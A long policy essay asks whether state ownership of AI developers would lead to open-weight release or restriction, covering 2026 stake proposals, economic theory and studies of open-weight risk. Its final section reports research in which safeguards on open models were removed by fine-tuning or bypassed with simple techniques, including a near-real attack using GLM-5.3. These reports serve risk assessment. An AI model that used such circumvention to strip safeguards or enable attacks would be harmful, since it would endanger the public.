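# Would Public Ownership of AI Labs Lead to Open Release or to Restriction?

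## What public ownership and open release mean, and who now proposes them

Public ownership of an AI developer means that a state owns all or part of a company or laboratory that builds AI models and has some power over its decisions. The idea entered US national politics in 2026, when a senator, the president and the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, each proposed a version of it. The stakes under discussion range from 5% to half of a company's shares, and two commentators have called for full nationalisation. Most of the debate has been about who should profit from AI and how a government might pass the profit on to households. A state that owned a leading developer would also have to decide whether to publish its models, withhold them or sell access to them.

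### Weights, release and access

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that a computer combines with a user's input to produce an answer. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and developers spend very large sums on finding good values for them. After training, the weights are a set of files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further on new examples. Further training can remove refusals that the developer built in, such as a refusal to help with a cyberattack.

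Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's computers and people send requests over the internet. The developer can charge for each request, watch for misuse, close an account or take the model down. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and gives up those controls over downloaded copies. A licence may forbid some uses, but to enforce it the developer has to find the offender and go to court. Open-weight release is narrower than full open source, since a developer can publish weights and still keep its training data and code secret.

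Nobody can reverse an open-weight release. A developer can delete the files from its own site, but it cannot delete or disable the copies other people have downloaded. An owner that withholds weights can still publish them later.

A state that owned a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, could publish the weights as a public good (open release). It could withhold the weights, or even hosted access, because their spread might cause harm (security restriction). Or it could withhold the weights to sell access or licences (commercial restriction). Outsiders may struggle to tell the two restrictions apart, because an owner with a commercial motive can always cite security. The owner's behaviour gives some clue. An owner worried about harm will turn away paying customers, while an owner who wants revenue has little reason to, and may publish an old model once it stops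 earning.

### Forms of public ownership

People often call all of this 'nationalisation'. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the term can hide as much as it explains. State ownership takes several forms, which differ in how much say they give the state over a release.

| Form | Example | The state's power over release |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency or national laboratory | NASA, Los Alamos | Officials can order or forbid a release, within the law |
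| State company | Électricité de France | The state picks the board and can set the policy through it |
| Public research organisation | CERN | Governments pay and help to govern; directors and scientists usually decide what to publish |
| Majority stake | General Motors after the 2008 crisis | The state can elect the board, but other shareholders keep legal rights |
| Minority stake with votes | Renault | The state has influence and needs allies to get its way |
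| Passive fund | A public pension fund | None in practice |

Shareholders seldom vote on products. They elect directors, who appoint the executives who decide what to publish. A state therefore controls release when it can choose or instruct those people, as it can in an agency, a state company or a company in which it holds most of the votes. With a smaller stake, it can only try to persuade them. Partial public ownership is common outside the United States. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, cite Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel as firms that public bodies own in part or in full. Public pension plans are more passive owners. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, reports that some of the largest American plans are likely to profit from AI shares well before any new federal fund exists. A plan with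 a small stake in Anthropic shares in the gains but has no real say in what the company publishes.

The size of a government's stake in a company can be a poor guide to its control over that company. The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and became its largest shareholder, yet under the terms Intel announced, the government has no board seat and votes with the board on most matters. In the steelmaker U.S. Steel, by contrast, the government holds a special "golden share". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), this share lets it veto plant closures and certain other business decisions, and it is unclear whether officials will want something similar from AI companies. A similar veto over model releases would let the government block a release but not order one.

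How long a state remains an owner also matters. Patterson and Mallaby write in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that after the 2008 financial crisis Washington held roughly 60% of General Motors and 92% of the insurer AIG, and that it had sold both holdings by about 2013. If either company had been an AI laboratory, five years would have been ample time to publish model weights that no later private owner could have withdrawn, whereas the next owner could have ended any secrecy the state had imposed.

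### Ownership is not regulation

A state acts as an owner when it uses votes, appointments or budgets inside a developer. It acts as a regulator when it uses law to bind developers, whether or not it owns any part of them. The two roles are easy to confuse in the events of 2026, when the US government restricted models from OpenAI and Anthropic while holding no stake in either company. At the start of July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). In the same week, SiliconANGLE reported, the Commerce Department lifted export controls it had imposed on Anthropic's newest models a few days earlier.

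A state can already impose security restrictions on private laboratories. Ownership would also let it order a release directly and give it a share of the profits. Ownership may change how the state regulates too, though observers disagree about whether it would intervene more or less. SiliconANGLE suggested that a stake might let the White House intervene more actively in the laboratories' research and sales. Axios connected the stake with a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a US-led international forum on AI standards, which might let the government invest while regulating more lightly. Either way, if a state-owned laboratory withholds its weights, ownership may not be the reason, because the same government might have made a private laboratory withhold them too.

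### The Trump and OpenAI stakes

OpenAI proposed a 'Public Wealth Fund' in an April 2026 policy paper. The fund would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to citizens. Altman had already been pitching a government stake to officials privately (Fortune, 2026). President Trump confirmed on 5 June that talks were under way. He has described an arrangement in which 'the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies' (Deutscher, 2026). Companies would donate the shares voluntarily, and Fortune (2026) cited industry estimates of between 1% and 5%.

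In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's proposed stake was 5%. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary. OpenAI wanted its rivals to give up similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had shown no sign of agreeing. The legal basis for a deal is also uncertain. The government bought into Intel with money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor plants, but a deal with the AI laboratories would probably need a new act of Congress. Patterson and Mallaby describe a lawsuit challenging even the Intel purchase on the ground that Congress must authorise the government to become part-owner of a listed company.

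Press accounts of the plan focus on how households might receive money. They mention no votes on model releases, and a holder of 5% could not win such a vote alone, so any effect on release would have to come through incentives. Axios observed that a stake would give the government a vested interest when it weighs whether to limit an OpenAI release. The government would have a financial reason to favour commercial restriction, because as a shareholder it would lose money if a safety rule delayed a product or if OpenAI gave its best model away.

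Intel is a small precedent. Mallaby, citing the New York Times, writes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the heads of other technology companies to ask them to consider Intel as a supplier. The government did this even though it had hardly any formal power over Intel. This is a single case involving a chipmaker, so it is weak evidence about AI models.

### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

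Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants to require AI companies to give up a much larger stake. He introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists it as S. 4825, with one sponsor, and shows that it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* called it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

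The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, giving the government 50% of every class of stock. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, which opposes the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to the government, reducing an investor's 10% stake to 5%. Because the tax applies to each class of stock, it would also dilute the high-vote shares that some founders use to control their companies. Later share issues would trigger the same tax.

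The shares would go into a fund under a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders draw up, and the Senate would confirm them. One seat is for a representative of 'public safety or national security interests'. The commission would cast all the fund's votes and place as many directors on each company's board as those votes allow. With exactly half the votes it could block any shareholder resolution that needs a majority, but could not pass one without help from other shareholders. (A company that underpaid the tax would owe shares up to 60%, which would give the commission a majority.)

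The bill does not address the release of weights or open-source models. The U.S. Senate text mentions the "distribution" of AI models once, in its definition of the AI services that make a company subject to the tax, and only for models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Its transparency rules require the commission to publish its votes every quarter and report each year on what its members did in the boardroom, but they do not require companies to disclose anything about their models.

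Release policy would therefore depend on how the commission and its directors read the bill's five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors may put these goals ahead of profit without fear of a shareholder lawsuit. A commission that cared most about public safety could withhold model weights, while one more concerned with competition could argue for publishing them, since small firms would get a strong model free. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies, and a single release policy for every laboratory might count as coordination.

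The need to stay solvent favours selling access, and so does the need to fund the payout. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, and no payout may require a sale of shares. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, puts the fund at $7 trillion, so the annual sum would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends but conceded, Roll Call notes, that many AI firms are not currently profitable. A commission under pressure to raise that much each year would face the same temptations as any owner seeking revenue.

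The senator presents the bill mostly as a way for the public to block or slow AI development. The press release describes using the votes to block harmful decisions and says the public would be able to slow AI down. The senator also told reporters that the public needs the power to 'say no'. Together with the payout rule, this makes the bill seem more likely to lead to restriction than to open release, although a commission with other priorities could change that.

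### National laboratories after a crash

The proposal closest to open release is a Guardian essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the two companies may never make a lasting profit, and that the government should turn them into public agencies if investors abandon them. They would split each company in two. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centres that run the models would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on fees.

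They write that under democratic oversight the most important models 'could become open, transparent and responsive' to the public's demands. They never mention publishing weights, and 'open' here may mean only open to scrutiny. The utility half of the plan suggests hosted access, because a utility charges customers for a service and keeps the equipment that provides it.

Open release is more plausible under their plan than under the others, because the government would take over only after investors had decided that the companies could not earn a return. It would then give up little revenue by publishing the weights. But the security reasons for withholding the weights would be as strong as before.

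### What private owners already do

Judging the effect of public ownership requires a comparison with what private owners do now, and their practices vary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell hosted access, though OpenAI and Google have published weights for some weaker models. Leading Chinese developers publish the weights of highly capable models, though the Chinese state now holds a stake in one of these developers, DeepSeek. Schneier and Sanders say that these free models are only a few months behind the leading American ones, and that people can run the large ones on private servers and the smaller ones on a laptop or phone.

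The same policy can therefore be a change in one country but not in another. If the US government took over OpenAI and kept selling hosted access, the public would have no less access to model weights than it has today. If the Chinese government took over a developer that publishes its weights and sold only hosted access, it would end a private owner's practice of open release.

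## What economic and political theory predicts a state owner would do

A company that sells access to a model loses those sales if it publishes the weights. A state owner would lose them too, but it could also weigh gains and harms to the public that don't affect a company's profits. Since the late 1950s, economists have argued that this makes public bodies better placed than companies to share knowledge. But a government may also withhold a model to stay ahead of its rivals, and officials may refuse to approve a release that could hurt their careers.

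### The public-good argument for release

Economists call something a public good when any number of people can use it without using it up, and when it is costly to keep anyone out. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, gives the periodic table as an example. Teaching people to read it may be expensive, but they can then keep using it at no further cost to anyone. Model weights are similar, because a million people can run copies of the same files without making any copy work less well.

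Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that if passing on information costs nothing, any charge for it shuts out people who would have gained from using it. From society's point of view, it should be 'available free of charge'. But an inventor who gives everything away earns nothing, so a company has to restrict use to pay for its research. The more of an invention's value the company captures, the more society underuses the invention. Arrow also expected companies to do too little research, because it is risky and other people get much of the benefit. He concluded that the government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, would have to finance it.

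Arrow thought that no legal protection could let an owner capture the full value of information, because using it productively reveals at least part of it. A developer that sells hosted access to a model, answering customers' queries over the internet, reveals much less because customers never receive the weights. Competitors can still gain some of the value from the model's outputs. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a paper that argues for publicly run AI, notes that OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models. Overall, hosted access weakens the argument that companies will invest too little in AI, as does their heavy spending. But it strengthens the argument that AI will be underused, because a developer can exclude almost everyone who does not pay.

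*A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reviews a 1996 book in which Terence Kealey argues that research would do better without government support. Even if he is right about who should pay for research, charging for a model that already exists still keeps some people from using it, which is Arrow's point about use.

However, a model with free weights still costs money to run. Tan and colleagues call weights on their own 'inert' because running a large model takes expensive computers and skilled staff. A state that wanted all its citizens to benefit might therefore do more good by offering a free hosted service than by releasing the weights. The public-good argument supports cheap access for everyone more strongly than it supports open weights.

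Weights matter most to people who want to study or alter a model. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, explains why an owner's control over who can use a discovery in their research can do more damage than a high price. When a discovery is mainly an input to further research, progress depends on many people trying competing ideas, and the owner can decide who gets to try. Nelson was writing about patents on genes and other scientific findings, but a company that withholds weights has the same power over people who want to build on its model.

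All this describes what a state ought to do. Arrow remarked that in an ideal socialist economy an inventor's reward would not depend on what users pay, and he cited two colleagues at the RAND Corporation who said that the Soviet Union worked this way. But the Soviet Union was also one of the most secretive states of its time, which suggests that a government can withhold knowledge even without a commercial motive.

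### Why public scientists publish

Nelson recalls that in his 1959 paper on basic research he preferred universities and public laboratories to company laboratories because the first two were 'much more conditioned to make research findings fully public'. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David set out to explain that conditioning in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985). They contrast scientists, who add to a common stock of knowledge, with technologists, who seek private returns from their discoveries.

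In David's later account, researchers receive a fixed salary because nobody can tell in advance whether exploratory work will succeed. Promotions, prizes, research money and reputation go to whoever is first with an important result, and a researcher who reports the same finding second gets little reward for it. Scientists therefore have to publish to prove they were first, and disclose their methods to convince their peers. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) call this rule of priority 'an incentive scheme for disclosure'.

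A state-owned AI laboratory would face this pressure only if it rewarded its staff in the same way. A government that bought OpenAI would acquire a business that sells a product, and the change of owner alone would not alter how that business promotes people. A team can also claim priority for a new training method without releasing the model's weights, by publishing a paper and some test results. The expectation that others can check a finding pushes somewhat further towards release, because outsiders cannot fully examine a model they cannot run.

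David contrasts open science with commercial research and with defence research, which restricts access to findings. Governments fund a great deal of both open science and defence research. Theory gives no reason to expect a publicly owned AI laboratory under a science ministry to have the same release policy as one under a defence ministry.

### What a state could lose

Under Arrow's ideal, a gain to a foreign user counts as much as a gain to a domestic one, but governments answer mainly to their own citizens. A state that owns a lab brings money into its country when foreign customers pay for hosted access. If it publishes the weights instead, those customers get the model for free, and their gains matter little to the government except as goodwill.

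Rival states can also download published weights. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic's public case for American leadership in AI combines a safety argument with the argument that the United States should keep a decisive advantage over China. A state owner that accepted the argument about China would see a release as reducing that advantage, even if nobody misused the model.

The state would also have more reason than a company to consider the damage from misuse. If criminals use a published model to shut down hospitals, the developer may pay for some of the damage, but patients, insurers and public services bear most of it. A company can ignore such harms when deciding whether to publish, just as it can ignore the benefits to people who would use the model for free. A state that considered both would have stronger reasons to publish and stronger reasons to withhold, and it would have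 to measure the harms and benefits of a given model to know which are larger.

Restriction also has strategic drawbacks. According to the Cairo Review, if Washington can delay or limit access to American models through an opaque process, foreign governments and developers will be more drawn to Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can take away. A government that cares about influence abroad might therefore publish a model even if it cares little about the welfare of the people who download it.

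### Blame and over-classification

Officials may weigh harm more heavily than the public would want them to. An official who approves a release that later helps an attacker will face hearings and headlines, but withholding a harmless model usually goes unpunished because nobody can name the companies or treatments it would have led to. A careful official would therefore withhold in doubtful cases, even where release would do more good than harm on average.

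The US government's classification of information provides evidence for this kind of bias. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired a commission on the subject, which reported in 1997. Its *Rethinking Classification* describes a 'default' to secrecy, in which staff classify 'more by rote than by reason' and give the benefits of classifying a document more weight than the drawbacks. Government Executive's *Panel* (1997) quotes the report as saying that secrets are 'whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret'. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Moynihan Commission calls for overhaul of secrecy system* (1997), the commission counted two million officials and one million contractors who could classify information.

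Much of what they protected seems to have been harmless. The Moynihan Commission's *Chairman's Foreword* quotes Senator John Kerry on the thousands of classified documents that a Senate committee had reviewed in its inquiry into missing prisoners of war. Kerry thought that at most a couple of hundred pages still mattered, and that secrecy more often than not served to hide 'negative political information'. Nearly twenty years later, Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious*, told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out. Amey, in *Testimony of Scott Amey about Burdens of Overclassification and Government Secrecy*, puts the secrecy system's cost to the government at $16.2 billion in fiscal year 2015.

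Fear of blame may not be the only cause of this pattern. Staff may also classify out of habit, or because the rules are vague and stamping a page takes less effort than deciding whether it needs to be secret. The bias can also change. By 1997 the number of classification decisions had fallen to its lowest level since the government began counting in 1979, and the commission credited agencies with serious efforts to improve.

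Few people know that a given secret document exists, but companies, universities and voters would know that the state owned a powerful frontier model and could press for access to it. Officials could satisfy most of them with hosted access, which can be switched off if something goes wrong. Officials who fear blame may therefore be more likely to refuse open release than to deny the public any use of the model.

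### What ownership changes

Officials who regulate private laboratories can fear blame just as much as officials who run public ones. Fear of blame might make governments cautious, but it is not a reason to expect more caution under public ownership. Whether ownership would make governments more cautious depends on what an owner can do that a regulator cannot.

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines how ownership affects services such as prisons. If a government could write a contract that covered every circumstance, it would get the same service from a contractor as from its own employees, and it would not matter who owned the prison. Ownership matters because real contracts don't cover everything, and the owner decides what happens in the cases they leave out. Economists call this power residual control rights.

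In their model, a manager can work on two kinds of improvement that no contract can specify. Effort *e* cuts costs by *c(e)* but lowers service quality by *b(e)*. Effort *i* raises quality by *β(i)* after costs. The effects of one more unit of effort are *c′*, *b′* and *β′*, and each unit costs the manager 1.

| Who decides | Cost-cutting stops when | Quality improvement stops when |
|---|---|---|
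| Society's ideal | *c′ − b′* = 1 | *β′* = 1 |
| Private owner-manager | *c′* = 1 | *β′*/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | *λ*(*c′ − b′*)/2 = 1 | *λβ′*/2 = 1 |

A private owner can cut costs without approval and does not bear the resulting loss of quality, so the owner cuts too far. To be paid for better quality, the owner has to bargain with the government and gives up half the gain, so the owner improves quality too little. A public manager needs approval for either change. The government could also replace the manager and still keep part of the gain, so the manager can bargain only over the rest. The public manager therefore has no more reward for raising quality than the private owner, and usually less, but also has less reason to cut costs. Public ownership is better mainly where cost-cutting would seriously damage quality.

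Hart and colleagues assume that the government is the only buyer, whereas an AI developer has millions of others, so the comparison with AI is loose. Their point about gaps in contracts still applies well. Where the law and its contracts don't specify what to do, a private developer can decide alone to skip a safety test, publish a risky model or stop publishing altogether. In a public laboratory, the state makes the final decision on all of these. Hart and colleagues add in a footnote that regulation can also count as an incomplete contract. A state with complete rules on the release of models would gain little from owning a laboratory. Current rules are far from complete. The Cairo Review describes agencies, cloud companies and the White House improvising in 2026 when they disagreed with Anthropic over access to its Fable 5 model.

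A private laboratory can publish unless an official stops it, whereas a public laboratory under close control needs an official's approval first. An official who fears blame will find it easier to leave a request unanswered than to impose a ban that a company can challenge in court.

Regulators can already block a release, so ownership mainly adds the power to order one. This supports the view that public ownership leads to openness, provided that the officials in charge want to use that power.

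Public managers' weaker incentives might indirectly make release more likely. A laboratory that improves its models slowly will fall behind the frontier, and releasing an outdated model sacrifices little revenue and gives rivals little that they lack. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a reply to Hart and colleagues, attributes those weak incentives to managers' lack of control rights and to soft budgets, meaning that the government tends to cover losses. A laboratory that can rely on a subsidy has less need to sell access. In both cases, the public would be more likely to get the weights, but the model would be weaker.

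### A worked example

The example below combines these considerations, using invented numbers. A state owns a laboratory whose one strong model brings in $12 billion from hosted access, $9 billion of it from domestic customers and $3 billion from foreign ones. Publishing the weights would end all these sales.

Unlike the other effects, the $9 billion cancels out in the state's calculation. The treasury loses it, but domestic customers save the same amount, so the country as a whole is no poorer. Arrow's reasoning supports this treatment, because in his account charging for information does harm only insofar as it discourages use.

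| Effect of publishing the weights | Value to the state (invented) |
|---|---|
| Domestic benefit beyond price savings, such as new users and adapted models | +$10 billion |
| Diplomatic gain | +$1 billion |
| Lost foreign revenue | −$3 billion |
| Lost lead over rivals | −$2 billion |
| Serious misuse, with probability *p* | −$100 billion |

Leaving misuse aside, release is worth 10 + 1 − 3 − 2 = $6 billion. The expected harm from misuse is *p* times $100 billion, so the state gains from release if *p* is below 6%.

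Suppose that fear of blame leads officials to weigh harm five times as heavily as the public does. They then act as if misuse would cost $500 billion, and the threshold falls to 6/500, or 1.2%. If the true probability is 3%, they will withhold a model whose release would have been worth $3 billion to the country on average.

An owner that counts only its sales never releases, however small *p* is, because it would lose $12 billion and gain nothing it counts. A private company might behave this way, and so might a state company ordered to maximise revenue or a public fund that must finance a yearly payout like the one in the Sanders bill.

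Finance ministries probably fall in between. Taxes have economic costs, so a ministry may value a dollar of revenue at more than a dollar in a customer's pocket. If it values each dollar at $1.30, the domestic sales no longer cancel out, and losing them costs the state $2.7 billion. The lost foreign revenue counts as $3.9 billion. Release is then worth only $2.4 billion, and the threshold is 2.4%.

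Nobody can undo a release, so the state should also consider waiting. Suppose that by holding the model back for a year, it would lose $1 billion of benefit but learn for certain whether publication would lead to the $100 billion harm. In billions of dollars, releasing now is worth 6 − 100*p*. Waiting is worth 5(1 − *p*), since the state would publish only if the model turned out to be harmless. Releasing now is better only if *p* is below about 1.05%. Real tests are less conclusive, which would make the effect smaller in practice. Still, an official who delays a release when the risk is 3% may be making a sensible choice for the country, and an outside observer could not easily tell this from fear of blame.

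Competition can raise the threshold, making the state more willing to publish even though publishing makes less difference. In a hypothetical case where a foreign developer has already published a model almost as good, the domestic benefit of a second release falls to $2 billion, the lost foreign revenue to $1 billion and the lost lead to zero, while the diplomatic gain stays at $1 billion. Criminals can already use the foreign model, so the marginal risk, the harm that this release adds, falls to $10 billion. Release is now worth only $2 billion before harm, but that is 20% of the marginal risk, so the threshold is 20%.

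When release carries little risk, a public owner would be more open than a company that depends on selling hosted access to its models. But some companies have few such sales to lose, and release models to attract developers or sell something else. Tan and colleagues point out that firms such as Meta benefit when open models become cheaper to run, because more of the value then goes to applications. Such a company may ignore the loss of a national lead and much of the possible harm from release. If the state took it over and counted these losses, it could release less than the company did.

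### Public AI and its supporters

Published forecasts differ partly because forecasters stress different parts of this calculation. Supporters of 'public AI', who want public bodies to fund, provide and govern AI models for general use, stress the domestic benefit. They also doubt that private companies will keep their models open. Tan and colleagues note that Meta's licence for its Llama models lets the company revoke permission to use them. They cite a report that Llama 4 would be the last model in the family, and add that Alibaba withdrew free access to its programming tool Qwen Code in April 2026. In their view, regulation can curb harmful conduct but does little to guarantee access, so public institutions should host and maintain models themselves.

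Some advocates of public ownership answer the charge that governments run technology badly with examples such as GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. GPS is an awkward example of openness, because the US military built it and, until 2000, deliberately degraded the free civilian signal while keeping the best version for itself.

Even committed supporters of public AI do not all expect open release. Tan and colleagues want everyone to be able to 'build, adapt, and use competitive models', which usually requires open weights, but this is more a proposal than a prediction, and they do not show that a government with a frontier model would agree. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper that shares two authors with *Position*, is more cautious. It presents public AI as an alternative to open source and imagines a public body that publishes summary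 statistics 'but not all model weights'. It accepts that transparency can conflict with safety and that complete transparency may not always be desirable.

Others support public AI for security reasons. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator quoted in Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI*, calls for publicly owned cloud infrastructure, data and models, partly so that private actors cannot dictate national security goals. An agency with that purpose would have little reason to publish its best model. Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, doubts the government could hire the people to build one, because it cannot match what private employers offer. If Lockwood is right, a state laboratory built from scratch would have older and weaker models, which are also the easiest to publish. A government that bought an existing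 laboratory would start with a frontier model, though it might struggle to keep the staff.

### Soft nationalisation

Writers on 'soft nationalisation' expect the state to extend its control over private laboratories gradually, without taking them over. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will begin with reporting and testing, then require permission for some activities, including the release of weights. Later it might move some development into classified projects. The government would seriously consider formal nationalisation only if these measures disappointed it or a crisis occurred. Possible triggers include a Chinese breakthrough and a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold.

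On this forecast, most restriction would come from the state as regulator, since the companies would remain private. In the rarer case of a takeover, the reason for it may predict release policy better than ownership itself does. A government that seizes a laboratory because it fears what a model can do has already decided that the risk, or the lead at stake, is large, so it would be unlikely to publish the weights afterwards. A government that rescues a failed company, as Schneier and Sanders propose, need not have made that judgment.

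If states tend to take over technologies they already consider dangerous, public owners will look secretive in the historical record even if ownership itself has no effect on secrecy. A fair test would compare public and private owners of equally sensitive technology.

### Political control

Critics of nationalisation worry that a government may want to influence a model's answers, a motive that the worked example leaves out. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that even a minority stake would give officials a way to do so. As a precedent, it cites the golden share in U.S. Steel, which the Trump administration used to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. Other examples, such as a regulator's threats to revoke broadcasters' licences, involve companies that the government does not own, so although they are good evidence that officials apply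 political pressure, they do little to show that ownership makes it worse.

R Street does not discuss weights, but its fear, if correct, suggests that a government owner would restrict them. People with the weights can retrain a model to remove a political slant that its owner built in, so a government that wanted to control the answers would keep the weights and offer only hosted access. It might still release the weights of a model that it wanted foreigners to adopt, hoping that most of them would not remove the slant.

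R Street also quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to identify the public interest with the interest of the existing companies. Kahn was describing regulated utilities. A government that both regulated AI and owned shares in a laboratory might protect the value of those shares by discouraging competitors from publishing weights. A study of only the state's own releases would miss any resulting loss of openness at other laboratories.

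### International laboratories

Some proposals would divide ownership among several states. Tan and colleagues mention a 'CERN for AI', named after the European physics laboratory, and an 'Airbus for AI', named after the aircraft maker, which would join many national bodies, each organised as a public utility. An 'Intelsat for AGI' would follow the satellite organisation that a group of governments founded in 1964. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

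These precedents suggest different policies on weights. CERN produces research for other scientists to use, so a laboratory closely modeled on it would publish its weights. Intelsat's members jointly owned satellites and sold communications capacity, so a laboratory closely modeled on it would sell hosted access and keep the weights, as would one modeled on a utility. The founders could depart from either precedent, for example by giving a "CERN for AI" a security mission, so the name alone is weak evidence of what such a laboratory would release.

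Joint ownership would also change the calculation. In the worked example, suppose that two-thirds of the $3 billion in foreign revenue comes from countries that join the project. That $2 billion becomes a transfer among members, like the domestic sales, so release is worth $8 billion instead of $6 billion and the threshold rises from 6% to 8%. Counting the gains to users in other member countries would raise the threshold further, but members would also have to count the harm in those countries, which would lower it. Voting rules could matter more than either effect. If every member could veto a release, the most cautious government would set the policy for all.

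## What experiments and measurements show about the risks and benefits of open weights

The previous section's worked example used invented figures for the harm and benefit of publishing a model, and nobody has measured those totals for a real one. Researchers have measured some of the parts, including how well open-weight models attack simulated networks, how many months they take to match closed models, and how much money their users save. Nearly all of this work concerns private companies' models, but it applies equally to state-owned ones because downloaded weights work the same way whoever paid for the training.

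### What a developer can no longer do

A developer that publishes its weights can no longer watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that it can no longer update safeguards either. If users find a way around a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can fix the problem for everyone at once. After an open-weight release, it can publish a corrected version, but an attacker can keep using the old one.

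Anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove a model's refusals, and people can also weaken them by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which users who adapted a model for harmless purposes damaged its safety training, and standard tests often missed the change. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the original model provides little information about modified copies. A useful test before release therefore has to cover what the model could do after someone has tried to make it dangerous.

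A developer gives up less control by publishing a model's weights if its controls were already weak. The controls on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, were weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but independent researchers also found weak controls. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 for what looked almost exactly like a real attack, and no hosting provider, including Z.ai, stopped them. If a state took over a developer like this and withheld its next model, the public would be safer only if the new owner also started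 to watch for misuse.

### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a risk assessment should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If an open model gives a criminal advice that was already available in a library, for example, the marginal risk may be small. Under their framework, an analyst names a specific threat, then assesses how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the open model adds, asks how hard it would be to defend against that addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to the research available at the time and judged most of it too incomplete to establish the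 marginal risk either way.

Many developers now use the concept of marginal risk. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that it requires a shared baseline, which is often hard to agree on. A new open model may add a great deal of risk compared with a search engine but very little compared with the best existing open model. Compared with a hosted model of the same strength, it may add only the risk from unmonitored use.

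The baseline also rises with every release. Suppose ten developers publish models in turn, each 5% better at some dangerous task than the best open model before it. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the tenth model is 63% better than the one they started from. A state laboratory that published whenever the marginal risk was small could contribute to such a series without making a decision that looked dangerous.

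### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI made this kind of assessment in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach 'High' capability, its threshold for serious concern, in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

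Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this by training the model as an attacker might, using OpenAI's own training tools. They trained one version on biological tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. Neither version reached the High level, and both did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below that level. In biology, the model may have been slightly more capable than other open models, but on most of the tests at least one of those already scored about as well.

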